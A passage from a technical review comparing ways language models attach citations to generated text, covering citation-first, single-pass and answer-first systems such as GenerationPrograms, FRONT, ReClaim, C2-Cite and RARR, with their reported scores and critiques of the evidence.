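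Checking time fell by 53% in summarization and by 41% in question answering, even though citations were shortened more in question answering. Readers probably don't read every word of a long document when they check a claim, which would explain why checking time doesn't fall in proportion to length. Still, cutting the time by around half is the strongest result in favour of the method, because short citations are meant to make checking faster.

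In question answering, the citation-first system beat ALCE on support by 39.5 points on AutoAIS but by only 6.8 points with human raters. ALCE's human score is hard to reconcile with the automatic table. If 26.9% of its sentences had no citation and all of those counted as unsupported, ALCE could not have scored above 73.1%, yet the raters gave it 87.6%. Either they judged only cited sentences or their sample had fewer uncited ones. In the first case, citations supported roughly 64% of all ALCE sentences, and the citation-first lead would be much larger than 6.8 points.

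In summarization, citation-first scored lower than ALCE on both measures, and human-rated support was 79.9% rather than 89.3%. ALCE had an easier test because it cited whole articles. But a reader who relies on the citation alone still meets nearly twice as many unsupported sentences with citation-first. The raters also found these judgments difficult. On 101 sentences judged by three people each, Fleiss' kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

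The small fine-tuned models did worse in almost every respect. Compared with a PRIMERA model trained to write without citations, the citation-first version scored 3.4 ROUGE-L points lower in summarization and 7.5 lower in question answering. Its AutoAIS scores of 64.4 and 52.7 were also well below those of the prompted versions. Slobodkin and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's size and its better handling of long inputs. The training sets were also small, with 475 examples for summarization and 393 for question answering. Whatever the cause, these results are evidence against the idea that selecting sources first is enough to produce well-supported text, since a weak model can still write sentences that its selected spans don't support.

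### Sentences that went beyond their spans

Of the 109 sentences the raters marked unsupported, roughly 46 had partial support, and the missing details were often close to the cited span. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the writing step mostly adds detail from nearby text, so a reader who finds the highlight insufficient can find the rest by reading a little further.

This is reassuring only for the partly supported sentences. The raters found no such support for about 63 others, and reading on may not help with those.

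Widening every citation to the full source sentence also tests the explanation. If the main problem were missing words from the same sentence, widening should fix most of the attribution failures. For the chain-of-thought variant, it raised AutoAIS only from 72.8 to 75.0 in summarization and from 89.3 to 91.5 in question answering. The fine-tuned joint variant rose much more, from 48.9 to 83.9 in summarization and from 44.9 to 69.2 in question answering. Its spans seem to have broken off in the middle of the relevant information. Some of its gain may also come from the classifier no longer having to judge ungrammatical fragments.

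The paper also tested an answer-first version with the same model and documents. Gemini wrote its usual text without citations, then a procedure adapted from an earlier system, RARR, generated questions about each sentence and looked for four-sentence passages that answered them. AutoAIS was 67.8 in summarization and 50.2 in question answering, lower than the scores of both prompted citation-first variants, even though the citations were longer, at 138 and 149 tokens. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of order than the ALCE comparison does. But the matching procedure also kept passages that contradicted a sentence, and a relevance model chose the candidates, whereas Gemini chose the spans in the citation-first system. A better matching procedure might have closed some of the gap.

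Selecting first also takes longer. The chain-of-thought variant needed about 50 seconds for a summary, 33 of them for selecting spans, while the ALCE prompt needed 9. For an answer, the variant needed 9.6 seconds and the ALCE prompt 6.7. Each step can pass its errors on to the next, although the authors expect the later steps to filter out some irrelevant spans.

These are the results from 2024. *LAQuer* later re-tested the method.

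### Programs that carry their own citations

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), a later system, ties the text more closely to its sources. Before writing any of the answer, GPT-4o writes a short program in which each line produces one sentence. Each line contains the numbers of the source sentences to use and the operation to apply: paraphrase one, compress it, copy it, or fuse several. Operations can be nested, and a line can also include an instruction. For the ferry, a line might fuse the two sentences of Passage A with the instruction "explain why the service stopped".

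The system then runs each operation as a separate prompt that contains only the instruction and the named source sentences. Those source sentences become the citation for the sentence the model writes, so every written sentence has a citation. The model can't use details from the surrounding text, because that text isn't in the prompt.

Wan and colleagues compared this with the ALCE prompt on GPT-4o, citing either whole documents or single sentences. The attribution scores are citation F1. The answer score is exact match (the share of known short answers that appear in the text) for the factual questions and ROUGE-L for the other tasks. Where ALCE has two answer scores, the first is for document citations and the second for sentence citations.

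| Task | System | Answer score | F1, documents | F1, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | ALCE prompt | 44.0, 42.3 | 62.7 | 54.2 |
| | GenerationPrograms | 41.0 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| Long-form questions | ALCE prompt | 39.4, 39.9 | 55.4 | 54.0 |
| | GenerationPrograms | 32.3 | 94.4 | 82.8 |
| Summarization | ALCE prompt | 19.5, 20.0 | 63.8 | 55.2 |
| | GenerationPrograms | 19.3 | 94.4 | 90.0 |

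The gains in attribution are large, and much of the improvement comes from citing more sentences. On the long-form questions, with document citations, the ALCE prompt left 40% of sentences uncited. GenerationPrograms raised precision from 88.2 to 99.2 and recall, which falls with every uncited sentence, from 46.8 to 91.1. So the inline model usually chose relevant documents when it cited, but it often didn't cite. An inline system that had to cite a source for every sentence would be a fairer comparison.

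In another of the paper's experiments, the team had GPT-4o extract relevant sentences from each document, then gave only those to the ALCE prompt. This selects evidence before writing but doesn't assign particular sources to particular sentences. Document-level F1 rose by 3.7 points on the factual questions and 2.9 on the long-form questions, and fell by 1.3 in summarization. The full program gained between 24 and 39 points. Selecting evidence early seems to do little unless the system also assigns specific evidence to each sentence.

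Correctness as measured by ROUGE-L fell by about seven points on the long-form questions, but the drop seems to reflect a difference in style. The ALCE prompt gives the model a finished answer to imitate, while the GenerationPrograms prompt gives it an example program, and GenerationPrograms outputs tend to be longer. When a language model graded correctness instead, ALCE scored 87.5 and GenerationPrograms 86.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two people compared 25 pairs of outputs with the reference answers and preferred GenerationPrograms, giving it an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ALCE.

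The authors conclude that their method doesn't reduce correctness, but their extra checks covered only the long-form questions. On the factual questions, exact match fell by three points with GPT-4o and document citations, and by 5.7 points when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4o. Extra length should improve exact match, and the loss remains unexplained.

A language model gave GenerationPrograms and ALCE the same ratings, 1.3 out of 3 for fluency and 3.0 out of 5 for coherence, even though GenerationPrograms writes each sentence separately. This might have been expected to harm the flow, since 30% of sentences in the earlier test improved when the model had access to the preceding text. Perhaps the instructions in the program make up for the missing context, since the model that writes them has access to everything. The judge may also have been too coarse to detect a difference, since it rated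 both systems' fluency close to the bottom of the scale.

A program's errors are also quick to find and fix. The team checked whether each operation's output followed from its input sentences. Where it didn't, the system generated five alternatives and took the first that passed. On the long-form questions, only 4.5% of operations needed this, and it raised sentence-level F1 from 82.8 to 85.5 and the time per answer from 12.7 to 14.5 seconds. The ALCE prompt produces no separate operations to repair, so the team generated five whole answers and kept the one with the best support score. This raised F1 from 54.0 to 69.3 but took 30 seconds instead of 3.7. On the factual questions, however, the same approach raised ALCE from 54.2 to 77.9, almost level with the 79.4 of an unrepaired program. The classifier that picked the best answer there also did the scoring, which inflates the result, but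 the repaired programs had the same advantage.

The programs can also provide citations for existing text. GPT-4o can write a program that would roughly reproduce a finished answer, and the sentences named in that program serve as citations. These citations had an F1 of 47.4 against human annotations of the relevant source sentences, compared with 7.8 for prompting a model for citations. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from working out how each sentence could be built from its sources, which a system can do before or after writing.

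### Plans made of questions

Researchers had used plans to make generated text more faithful before they used them for citation. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LongT5, a model with 3 billion parameters, to read ten passages, list the questions the answer should cover, and then write the answer with inline citations. In one version, the model writes the questions itself. In the other, a separate model first attaches five questions to each passage, and the writing model copies the ones it needs.

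All versions used the same base model, passages and training answers, so this comparison is better controlled than those above, although the copying version also gets the attached questions as input.

| Plan | ROUGE-L | AutoAIS | Fully supported, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.72 | 72.64 | 46.9% |
| Questions made up by the model | 63.49 | 74.16 | 49.4% |
| Questions copied from the passages | 72.98 | 74.35 | 58.3% |

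Planning raised AutoAIS by less than two points. Human raters, who looked at 50 answers per system, saw a clear benefit from copied questions and little from invented ones. Answers planned with copied questions shared fewer long word sequences with the passages than answers written without a plan, so copying the questions didn't lead the model to copy its sentences too.

These models plan first, but they still put their citations in the answer text. Fierro and colleagues also tried citing earlier, with a citation after each question in the plan and none in the answer. AutoAIS fell from 74.16 to 61.49. When they treated the passage behind each copied question as the citation, it fell from 74.35 to 63.79. Choosing the source earlier made support worse in both cases, which counts against the citation-first position. This is probably because their model could still see all ten passages while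 it wrote, so nothing restricted a sentence to the passage planned for it. The span-based and program-based systems restrict the writing step much more. The results suggest that choosing sources early helps only if the choice limits what the model writes afterwards.

The team also ran its model on the ALCE benchmark without further training. Raters found full support for 88.1% of its sentences, against 76.5% for ChatGPT with the inline prompt. Its answers were less often correct, with an average score of 17.3 across the three datasets, against 24.4 for ChatGPT. The gap in support can't be credited to planning alone, because the team's model had trained on thousands of cited answers, while ChatGPT had seen a few examples in its prompt.

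### How short a citation can be

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters the same long documents, cut into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, citation F1 was highest with chunks larger than the smallest size available, usually four to eight sentences. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.372 with single-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. Overall correctness hardly changed.

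Wang and colleagues suggest that single sentences lose the context that makes them usable as evidence, for example when one sentence names a person and the next describes what that person did. The scoring may also put single sentences at a disadvantage, because precision here is the share of cited chunks that contain relevant information. If only one of eight sentences is relevant, citing all eight as a single chunk gives a precision of 1, while citing each separately gives 1/8.

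The models in that study wrote and cited in one pass, so the result doesn't directly test choosing spans in advance. GenerationPrograms, a citation-first system, also scores lower when it cites sentences instead of documents. Its F1 falls by 4 to 12 points, though its answer scores stay the same.

One possible remedy is to search for small units of text while keeping their context. *SPIRE* (Rainey, Acar and Sezer, 2026) retrieves single sentences from web pages, but attaches the page title and section headings to each sentence before the search. On ambiguous factual questions, a language model judged 61.5% of the retrieved citations helpful, compared with 41.0% without titles and headings. The figure rose to 81.3% when a model then read each sentence with its surrounding text and kept only what the question required. Rainey and colleagues scored the citations but no written answers, so their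 results support only the part of the argument about selecting sources.

### A claim-first system at TREC 2026

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with much stronger models. It takes the top 40 documents for a question and keeps up to 80 sentences as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, extract up to 90 short factual claims, each with the number of an evidence sentence. Each claim then becomes one sentence of 12 to 28 words, which may cite only the sources attached to that claim. The final answers run to almost 1,000 words.

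On the development questions, the retrieved documents contained 98.4% of the facts rated vital, but the selected evidence sentences contained only 71.0%. A model that writes from the selection cannot recover the missing facts. On a test with eight topics, two variants that extracted quotations first scored 0.254 and 0.237 for supported vital facts, compared with 0.343 for the submitted design.

Starting from evidence didn't guarantee good citations either. Irankhah and colleagues added a final check in which GPT-4.1 mini compared each sentence with its cited document and removed the citation if it found no support. On the development questions, citation precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 by the team's own assessment, while recall stayed at 0.731. As in the ferry answer, deleting a bad citation raises precision but doesn't add support for any sentence.

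In the submitted answers, the check left 1,948 of 8,003 units (24.3%) without a citation. These units stayed in the text, although the system had derived each from a source. Some may have lost a good citation because the checking model saw at most 4,000 characters of each document. The official evaluation measured reader preference and coverage of the wanted facts, so it provides no independent figure for citation support.

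The team didn't build a control system that uses the same models and documents but writes first and cites afterwards. Without one, we can't attribute the precision of 0.926 or the missing citations to the order of the steps. The same applies to the style of the answers, which the team describes as lists of facts with weak transitions and little synthesis. A more specific explanation for the style may be that the prompt forbids merging claims and that the sentences appear in the order in which a program selected them, with no later step to connect them.

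## The case for citing within a single pass

Splitting the work into selecting, planning and writing takes several model calls, and each step can lose something the next one needs, as Irankhah and colleagues' selection step did. The alternative is to give one model the question and the documents and have it generate the text and citations together in one sequence.

Citing within a single pass saves time. Separate selection steps slowed the staged systems, and adding citations afterwards also takes time. In *Cite Before You Speak*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) rejected a separate citing step for an Amazon shopping assistant because it would slow down every response.

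Advocates also argue that one-pass training can tie a claim to its source. Each training example is a single string containing both the answer and its citations, so the same loss trains one model both to word the answer and to choose its sources. Slobodkin and colleagues' fine-tuned system instead trained a separate model for each step, so a badly written sentence did not affect how the first model learned to select.

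One-pass systems differ in what comes first within the sequence. Let h be everything that the model has written so far. For the next sentence s and its citation c, the two orders are:

- source before claim: p(c | x, D, h) · p(s | x, D, h, c)
- claim before source mark: p(s | x, D, h) · p(c | x, D, h, s)

In the ferry example, a source-before-claim model would first copy "Divers have found cracks in the supports of the pier" from Passage A and then write that cracks had stopped the ferry. A claim-before-mark model would write the claim and then add "(A)". The source-before-claim order also counts as citation-first generation under the definitions used so far, but it needs no separate selection step.

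### Quotes first, then the answer

In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models to quote before answering, using a method called FRONT. The model first lists quotes, each with its document number. It then writes a marker followed by the answer, whose sentences cite the quoted documents by number.

To create the training data, ChatGPT answered real search queries from five retrieved documents, with inline citations. A filter removed uninformative and poorly supported answers, leaving about 8,000. ChatGPT then extracted the passages that supported each statement. So the model learns to quote before answering, even though ChatGPT wrote the answers in its training data before extracting the quotes.

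In the first training stage, the model learns to reproduce the quotes and the answer as one string. Huang and colleagues found that the resulting answers sometimes disagreed with their own quotes, so they added a second stage, which uses direct preference optimization. Each training pair has the same question and documents x and the same quotes g, but two different answers. The preferred answer y₊ is ChatGPT's, and the rejected answer y₋ comes from a smaller model that was only prompted. With π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, the loss for one pair is

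−log σ( β · log[π_θ(g, y₊ | x) / π_ref(g, y₊ | x)] − β · log[π_θ(g, y₋ | x) / π_ref(g, y₋ | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

The quotes drop out of this formula. Each probability splits into π(g | x) · π(y | x, g), and because g is the same in both halves, its terms cancel:

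−log σ( β · log[π_θ(y₊ | x, g) / π_ref(y₊ | x, g)] − β · log[π_θ(y₋ | x, g) / π_ref(y₋ | x, g)] )

The second stage trains what the model writes once the quotes are in place, so it gives no direct signal about which quotes to choose.

Huang and colleagues' ablation is the closest available test of order alone. It compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the ALCE benchmark, which has ambiguous factual questions (ASQA), "how" and "why" questions (ELI5) and questions whose answer is a list (QAMPARI). Each cell gives correctness, then citation F1. QAMPARI has two correctness scores, recall (five right answers count as full marks) and precision.

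| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited answers, no quotes | 40.3; 65.6 | 9.6; 41.2 | 12.9 and 21.1; 21.4 |
| Quotes first | 39.0; 67.4 | 10.0; 46.2 | 12.2 and 20.0; 22.5 |
| Quotes first, then preference training | 40.8; 73.6 | 9.2; 56.9 | 11.5 and 21.4; 24.8 |

Quoting first raised citation F1 by 1.8, 5.0 and 1.2 points, while correctness rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the F1 gains were 1.8, 4.7 and 0.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on cited answers had a much larger effect, raising the 7B model's scores from 17.6 to 65.6 on ASQA and from 4.5 to 41.2 on ELI5, compared with prompting it with examples.

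Even the modest gains may have causes other than the order. The quote-first model was also trained on thousands of extracted quotes that the other model's training data lacked, and it produces more text before its answer. A model trained to write the same quotes after its answer would separate these effects, but the ablation doesn't include one.

Preference training added 6.2, 10.8 and 2.3 points for the 7B model, more than quoting first did. It's unclear how much of this gain depends on the quotes. The rejected answers came from a weaker model and were worse in general, so the loss also rewards writing like ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues didn't apply preference training to the model without quotes, which might have improved too.

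Another variant had ChatGPT extract the quotes and put them into the prompt of a separately trained model. On ELI5 this variant scored 44.4, compared with 41.2 for the model without quotes and 46.2 for the model that wrote its own. Quotes chosen by another model therefore provided more than half of the benefit on that dataset. The remaining 1.8 points offer some support for having one model do both jobs, but such a small difference on one dataset is weak evidence.

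FRONT's quotes are not always real, because nothing forces the model to copy exactly. Human raters gave them average authenticity scores of 0.94 on ASQA, 0.92 on ELI5 and 0.86 on QAMPARI, where 1 means every quote came from the document it named.

A user can also get this order by asking for it. Anthropic's prompting documentation has advised users with long documents to ask Claude to extract the relevant quotes before doing the task.

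### Alternating sources and claims

FRONT puts all of its quotes at the start, so when the model writes its last sentence, the supporting quote may be far back in the text. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts each source next to its claim. Its method, ReClaim, produces a sequence r₁, c₁, r₂, c₂ and so on, where each r is a reference copied from the passages and each c is the claim it supports. The claims joined together form the answer. In the original paper each reference comes before its claim, although *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), which uses ReClaim as a baseline, describes it as citing after each claim.

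To keep the references genuine, the software stores every sentence of the passages in a prefix tree, where sentences that begin with the same words share a branch. While writing a reference, the model can choose only words that continue a branch. At the end of a sentence, it either starts another reference sentence or moves on to the claim. Without the prefix tree, only 72% to 78% of the reference text matched the passages.

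ReClaim has two fine-tuned versions. In the unified version, one model writes everything and has access to all the passages throughout. In the interleaved version, two models alternate. The reference model receives the passages, while the claim model receives only the references and claims written so far. The interleaved version fits the idea of a single pass only loosely, since it switches models and inputs at every step, but it still writes one sequence from left to right.

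The next table compares systems built on Llama 3 8B. ExpertQA is a set of questions written by specialists. Each cell gives the percentage of answer sentences that are supported, then correctness. For ASQA and ELI5, the team used passages known to be useful, so those scores aren't comparable with FRONT's above.

| System | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE prompt | 54.7; 55.2 | 42.8; 20.5 | 51.4; 20.2 |
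| ReClaim, prompted with three examples | 77.7; 50.7 | 78.3; 17.9 | 79.8; 12.6 |
| ReClaim, unified | 68.2; 53.3 | 69.4; 19.9 | 70.0; 16.4 |
| ReClaim, interleaved | 92.1; 53.5 | 89.9; 17.8 | 90.1; 14.0 |

With the same untrained model, the prompted version scores 23 to 36 points higher than the ALCE prompt. This seems to be strong evidence for putting the source first, though part of the gain is doubtful. The classifier checks each claim against the reference as the model wrote it, so a claim can score as supported by a reference that the model has altered. This version had no prefix tree, so about a quarter of its reference text didn't match the passages.

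The comparison between the two fine-tuned versions is more informative because both put the reference before the claim and learned from the same examples. The interleaved version still scored 20 to 24 points higher on support than the other, which reached about 70%. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the claim model, which can't draw on text outside its references. Putting the reference first made this restriction possible. The result fits the pattern among staged systems, where choosing sources early helped mainly when it limited what the model could use afterwards.

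Further tests also point to the claim-writing step. When the team fine-tuned only the claim model and used a prompted model for the references, support stayed between 84% and 90%. When they fine-tuned only the reference model and had an ordinary model summarize each reference, support rose to between 94% and 98%, but faithful summaries don't necessarily answer the question, and correctness on ASQA fell from 53.5 to 33.0.

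The interleaved version also scored lower on correctness than the ALCE prompt, by 1.7 points on ASQA, 2.7 on ELI5 and 6.2 on ExpertQA. It loses some of the efficiency of a single pass because the model writes out every cited sentence, which often makes the output more than twice as long as the answer alone. Xia and colleagues add that their template requires a source for every claim and works poorly for questions whose answers must combine several sources.

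### Asking for marks after the claim

The more common order is to put a short citation mark after each claim, which adds very little text. Gao and colleagues' ALCE prompt set this pattern in 2023 with an instruction to cite, a few worked examples and five numbered passages.

How well citing within a single pass works depends heavily on the model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* gave seven models the same two examples. On ASQA, Llama 2 7B had a citation F1 of 24.8. Llama 3 8B, released about nine months later, had 66.1, well above GPT-3.5's 52.2. The paper suggests that developers had begun to train their models for this kind of task.

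The paper also fine-tuned the six open models on about 43,600 cited answers. On new questions from the same dataset, all six reached an F1 of about 80. On ASQA, the four newer models did worse than with prompting alone. Three of those four supported slightly more sentences after fine-tuning, but their precision dropped by 9 to 20 points, so they had mostly learned to add unnecessary citations. Training did teach the models to tie claims to sources, but it also taught them to cite in a way that worked better on one dataset than on another.

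Zeng and colleagues tested whether asking for citations changes the answer itself. Despite their paper's title, the assistant puts its citations after the statements. Using the same model, they compared a citation prompt with a carefully tuned prompt that didn't mention citing, and measured the share of claims supported by any of the retrieved product information. On real customer questions, the citation prompt raised that share from 83.9% to 95.5%. On an easier artificial set, where nearly all the retrieved reviews were relevant, the share rose from 96.5% to 98.7%.

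The gain is surprisingly large, given that the citations come after the text they support. One explanation is that the instruction to cite affects the model before it writes a claim, since the whole answer has to be something it can cite. A further test fits this explanation. On 60 questions where none of the retrieved material was relevant, the model always admitted that it lacked the information when given the citation prompt, while only 36.7% of the answers from the other prompt were consistent with the product facts.

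The citations were less reliable, so the prompt improved the text more than it helped readers trace claims. On the real questions, about 71% of citations were correct, and only half of the sentences with citations had all of them correct.

In a two-week trial with over 10 million customers, answers with better grounding raised engagement by 3% to 10%, though engagement doesn't measure accuracy. When the team added the citation instructions to the prompt shared by all the assistant's features, other features got worse and citations appeared where nobody wanted them. To fix this, the team stored the processed citation instructions separately in memory and left them out when the model wrote for other features, which avoids reprocessing the shared prompt.

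### Training the mark

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained models to end each statement with the numbers of its supporting sentences in a long document. Their training examples, like FRONT's, started from finished answers. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) did without labelled citations. Their method gives citations a high reward if deleting the cited sentences from the document makes the model's own statement much less likely, and keeping only those sentences leaves it likely.

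Yu and colleagues change the mark itself. Their method, C2-Cite, gives each document a single citation token and sets its vector to the average of the vectors of all the word-pieces in the document. At each position in the answer, a small classifier decides whether ordinary text or a citation comes next. If it chooses a citation, the model's internal state h_t passes through a learned transformation and the result is compared with each document's vector:

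z = W · h_t + b, p(cite document i) = softmax over i of (cᵢ · z)

Here cᵢ is the vector for document i, and softmax turns the similarity scores into probabilities. The model picks a citation by content, whereas an ordinary model would predict a digit. Another term in the loss encourages later words to attend to earlier citation tokens, though this effect weakens with distance. Each citation follows its own claim and can influence the next claim.

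The best comparison uses the same training data with and without these changes, again on Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives correctness, then citation F1.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.2; 47.1 | 9.0; 25.8 | 16.0; 25.6 |
| C2-Cite | 48.8; 75.3 | 10.7; 54.8 | 13.8; 29.6 |
| C2-Cite without document vectors | 40.9; 48.8 | 9.6; 38.5 | 8.5; 26.1 |
| FRONT | 42.8; 72.0 | 9.8; 51.2 | 9.5; 27.6 |

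On ASQA, the document vectors account for nearly all of the gain in F1. C2-Cite also beats FRONT, which quotes its sources first, on every score. This shows that a model can cite well when it marks its sources afterwards. It doesn't show that marking afterwards is better, because the two systems differ in training data and method. C2-Cite also processed more questions per second than FRONT and the two other systems in the speed test.

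*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds more detail to the mark. After each sentence, the model lists the supporting source sentences and labels each as a quotation, a compression (a summary of what the source contains) or an inference. In the ferry example, "The service was suspended for about two years" would need the dates in A and B, both labelled as inferences. GPT-4o labelled existing answers for the training set, and experts corrected the labels.

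The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,540 of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those with higher scores. Each score is the sum of two rewards. The wording reward matches each generated sentence to the closest sentence in a reference answer and measures the ROUGE-L between them. The provenance reward matches each reference sentence to the closest generated one and measures how well their lists of sources and labels agree.

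| Training | BLEU | Provenance F1 | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8 | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| With both rewards | 42.2 | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| With the provenance reward only | 24.6 | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| With the wording reward only | 11.9 | 24.7 | 2.20 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference. When the team rewarded only provenance, the citations improved by nine points, but the wording moved far from the reference. So a single pass doesn't automatically make claims match their sources. Citations and wording compete in training, and the balance depends on the weight the designers give each.

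Oddly, rewarding wording alone made the wording worse. The wording reward averages over the sentences the model writes, so a short answer with a few safe sentences can score well. The provenance reward averages over the reference sentences and penalizes omissions, which may be why both rewards were necessary.

Wei and colleagues report that GenProve beat all 14 models they compared it with, including GPT-5, whose provenance F1 was 17.9. This comparison overstates the difference in ability. A source counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the annotation, so a model scores nothing for citing a different sentence that supports the claim equally well. GenProve had trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. Inferences were much harder than quotations for all the models to label.

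### Citations and correct answers

Training a model to cite can make its answers worse. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same answers with and without citations, and the version trained with citations gave less correct answers. They suggest that the markers disrupt patterns learned in pre-training and draw the model's attention away from the content. Their remedy is the document vector, which adds information to the marker that the model can use. In the table above, C2-Cite scores higher on correctness than ordinary fine-tuning on ASQA and ELI5, and its correctness falls when the vectors are removed. The remedy is incomplete, though, because C2-Cite still scores lower than ordinary fine-tuning on QAMPARI, 13.8 against 16.0.

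Without fine-tuning, the effect is less consistent. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, asked eight models questions about videos, with and without an instruction to cite the relevant moments. They conclude that citing slightly hurts on questions about what happens in a video and often helps on questions that require reasoning, but their figures support this only weakly. On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose for four models and fell for four, with changes from a 9-point gain to a 6.2-point loss. Because each set had only 100 questions, many of these changes reflect just a few answers.

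The same experiment offers stronger evidence for citing in one pass. The team also had each model add citations to its own uncited answers. On the reasoning questions, the three Gemini models' citations had an F1 of 63 to 67 when written with the answer and 44 to 47 when added later. Citations added later tended to link abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video. On the simpler questions, the Gemini models scored about the same either way. The five open models split on the reasoning questions, with three doing better when they added citations later.

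### Which sentences get a mark, and where

A model that cites as it writes also has to decide which sentences need a citation, and often leaves too many without one. Zeng and colleagues' assistant cited a source in 87% of its sentences on the artificial questions but only 52% on the real ones. In the video experiment, Gemini 3 Flash cited evidence for 88% of the checkable sentences in its reasoning answers, Gemini 3 Pro for 63% and one of the open models for 23%.

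C2-Cite trains a classifier inside the model to make this decision. *Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025) makes it in a separate step called pre-attribution. Despite its name, this step works on finished sentences, so it belongs to answer-first citation. A classifier uses 24 features of a sentence, such as its length and the number of names in it, to predict whether it needs no source, one source or several. The system then chooses a matching method based on that prediction.

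On a dataset the team relabelled by hand, the classifier was right 95.7% of the time, and matching each sentence to its closest quote improved from 70.9% to 74.9%. On the two datasets with their original labels, the classifier was right 63.9% and 70.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing "one source" (about 63% and 71%). Either the original labels are too noisy to learn from, or surface features are poor predictors of how many sources a sentence needs. A model that writes and cites in the same pass at least has the documents in its context when it determines how many to cite.

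Less is known about where citation marks fall within a sentence. Some designs fix the position in advance. GenProve always puts its list at the end of the sentence, and ReClaim's training data breaks answers into clauses, each with its own reference. Where the model is free to choose, the usual scores don't reflect its choice, because ALCE pools all the citations in a sentence before checking them. "The ferry stopped in March 2019 (A) and returned in May 2021 (B)" gets the same score as "The ferry stopped in March 2019 and returned in May 2021 (A, B)". The first version is easier to check because it shows which passage supports each date. It also changes the order of generation, because the model has already cited A when it writes the second half of the sentence.

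## The case for writing the answer first

A model that cites as it writes has to choose sources before the answer is complete. Advocates of answer-first citation think this is too early. Once the text is final, the system can identify which claims need support and search for evidence using each claim's final wording.

Separating writing from citing may also improve the writing. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, argue that language models have become good at deciding what to discuss and how to present it, but often get individual facts wrong. On this view, the model should arrange and combine material freely, and a later step should correct the factual errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, add that having a model answer and annotate at the same time makes the task harder.

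Answer-first citation also works on text from any source, including a closed commercial model or a person. Yu and colleagues, whose own method cites during writing, acknowledge that tracing sources afterwards suits models without special training, though the second stage requires extra computation. The search can wait until a reader asks about a particular phrase, as in *LAQuer*. When the search finds no support, the system can rewrite the claim or remove it. Saxena and colleagues recommend writing the answer first as the default for high-stakes uses, mainly because it covered more of the reference citations in their tests.

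### Draft, search, revise

RARR takes a passage that any model has written and returns a revised passage with up to five snippets of evidence. Most of the work falls to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which follows a few worked examples:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover every checkable point in the passage.
2. Google Search finds five web pages for each question. A program cuts the pages into windows of four sentences, and a relevance model keeps the best window.
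3. PaLM works out how the passage and the snippet would each answer the question, and decides whether the two answers agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the passage to match the snippet, with as few changes as possible. A program rejects very large edits.

The closed-book ferry draft began "Storm damage to the pier stopped the ferry in 2019". RARR might generate a question about why the ferry stopped and use it to retrieve Passage A. The draft's answer is storm damage and the passage's is cracks in the supports, so PaLM would change the sentence to "Cracks in the supports of the pier stopped the ferry in 2019".

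An editor could reach perfect support by replacing the whole draft with a retrieved document, so the team also measured how much of the draft survived. For a draft x and a revision y:

preservation = intent · max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Intent is 1 if human raters find that the revision fully keeps the draft's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the number of single-character changes that turn x into y. In one example, RARR corrected the year of an Indian pay commission's report from 2016 to 2015. That changes one character in 131 and gives a score of 0.99.

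The next table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages. Both used the evidence from RARR's search. Support is the percentage of sentences that human raters judged fully supported, and preservation scores are multiplied by 100.

| Drafts | Editor | Support before | Support after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 |
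| | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning chains | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 |
| Dialogue replies | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 |

EFEC increased support more, but it often cut a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept most of the text, but more than half of the sentences in every set still lacked support after its revisions. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand, they reached full support with a preservation score of 88, so the drafts could be repaired.

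One cause is that RARR edits a claim only when the evidence disagrees with it. If the search finds nothing relevant, the claim stays as it is. Gao, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute, and that some of these are made up.

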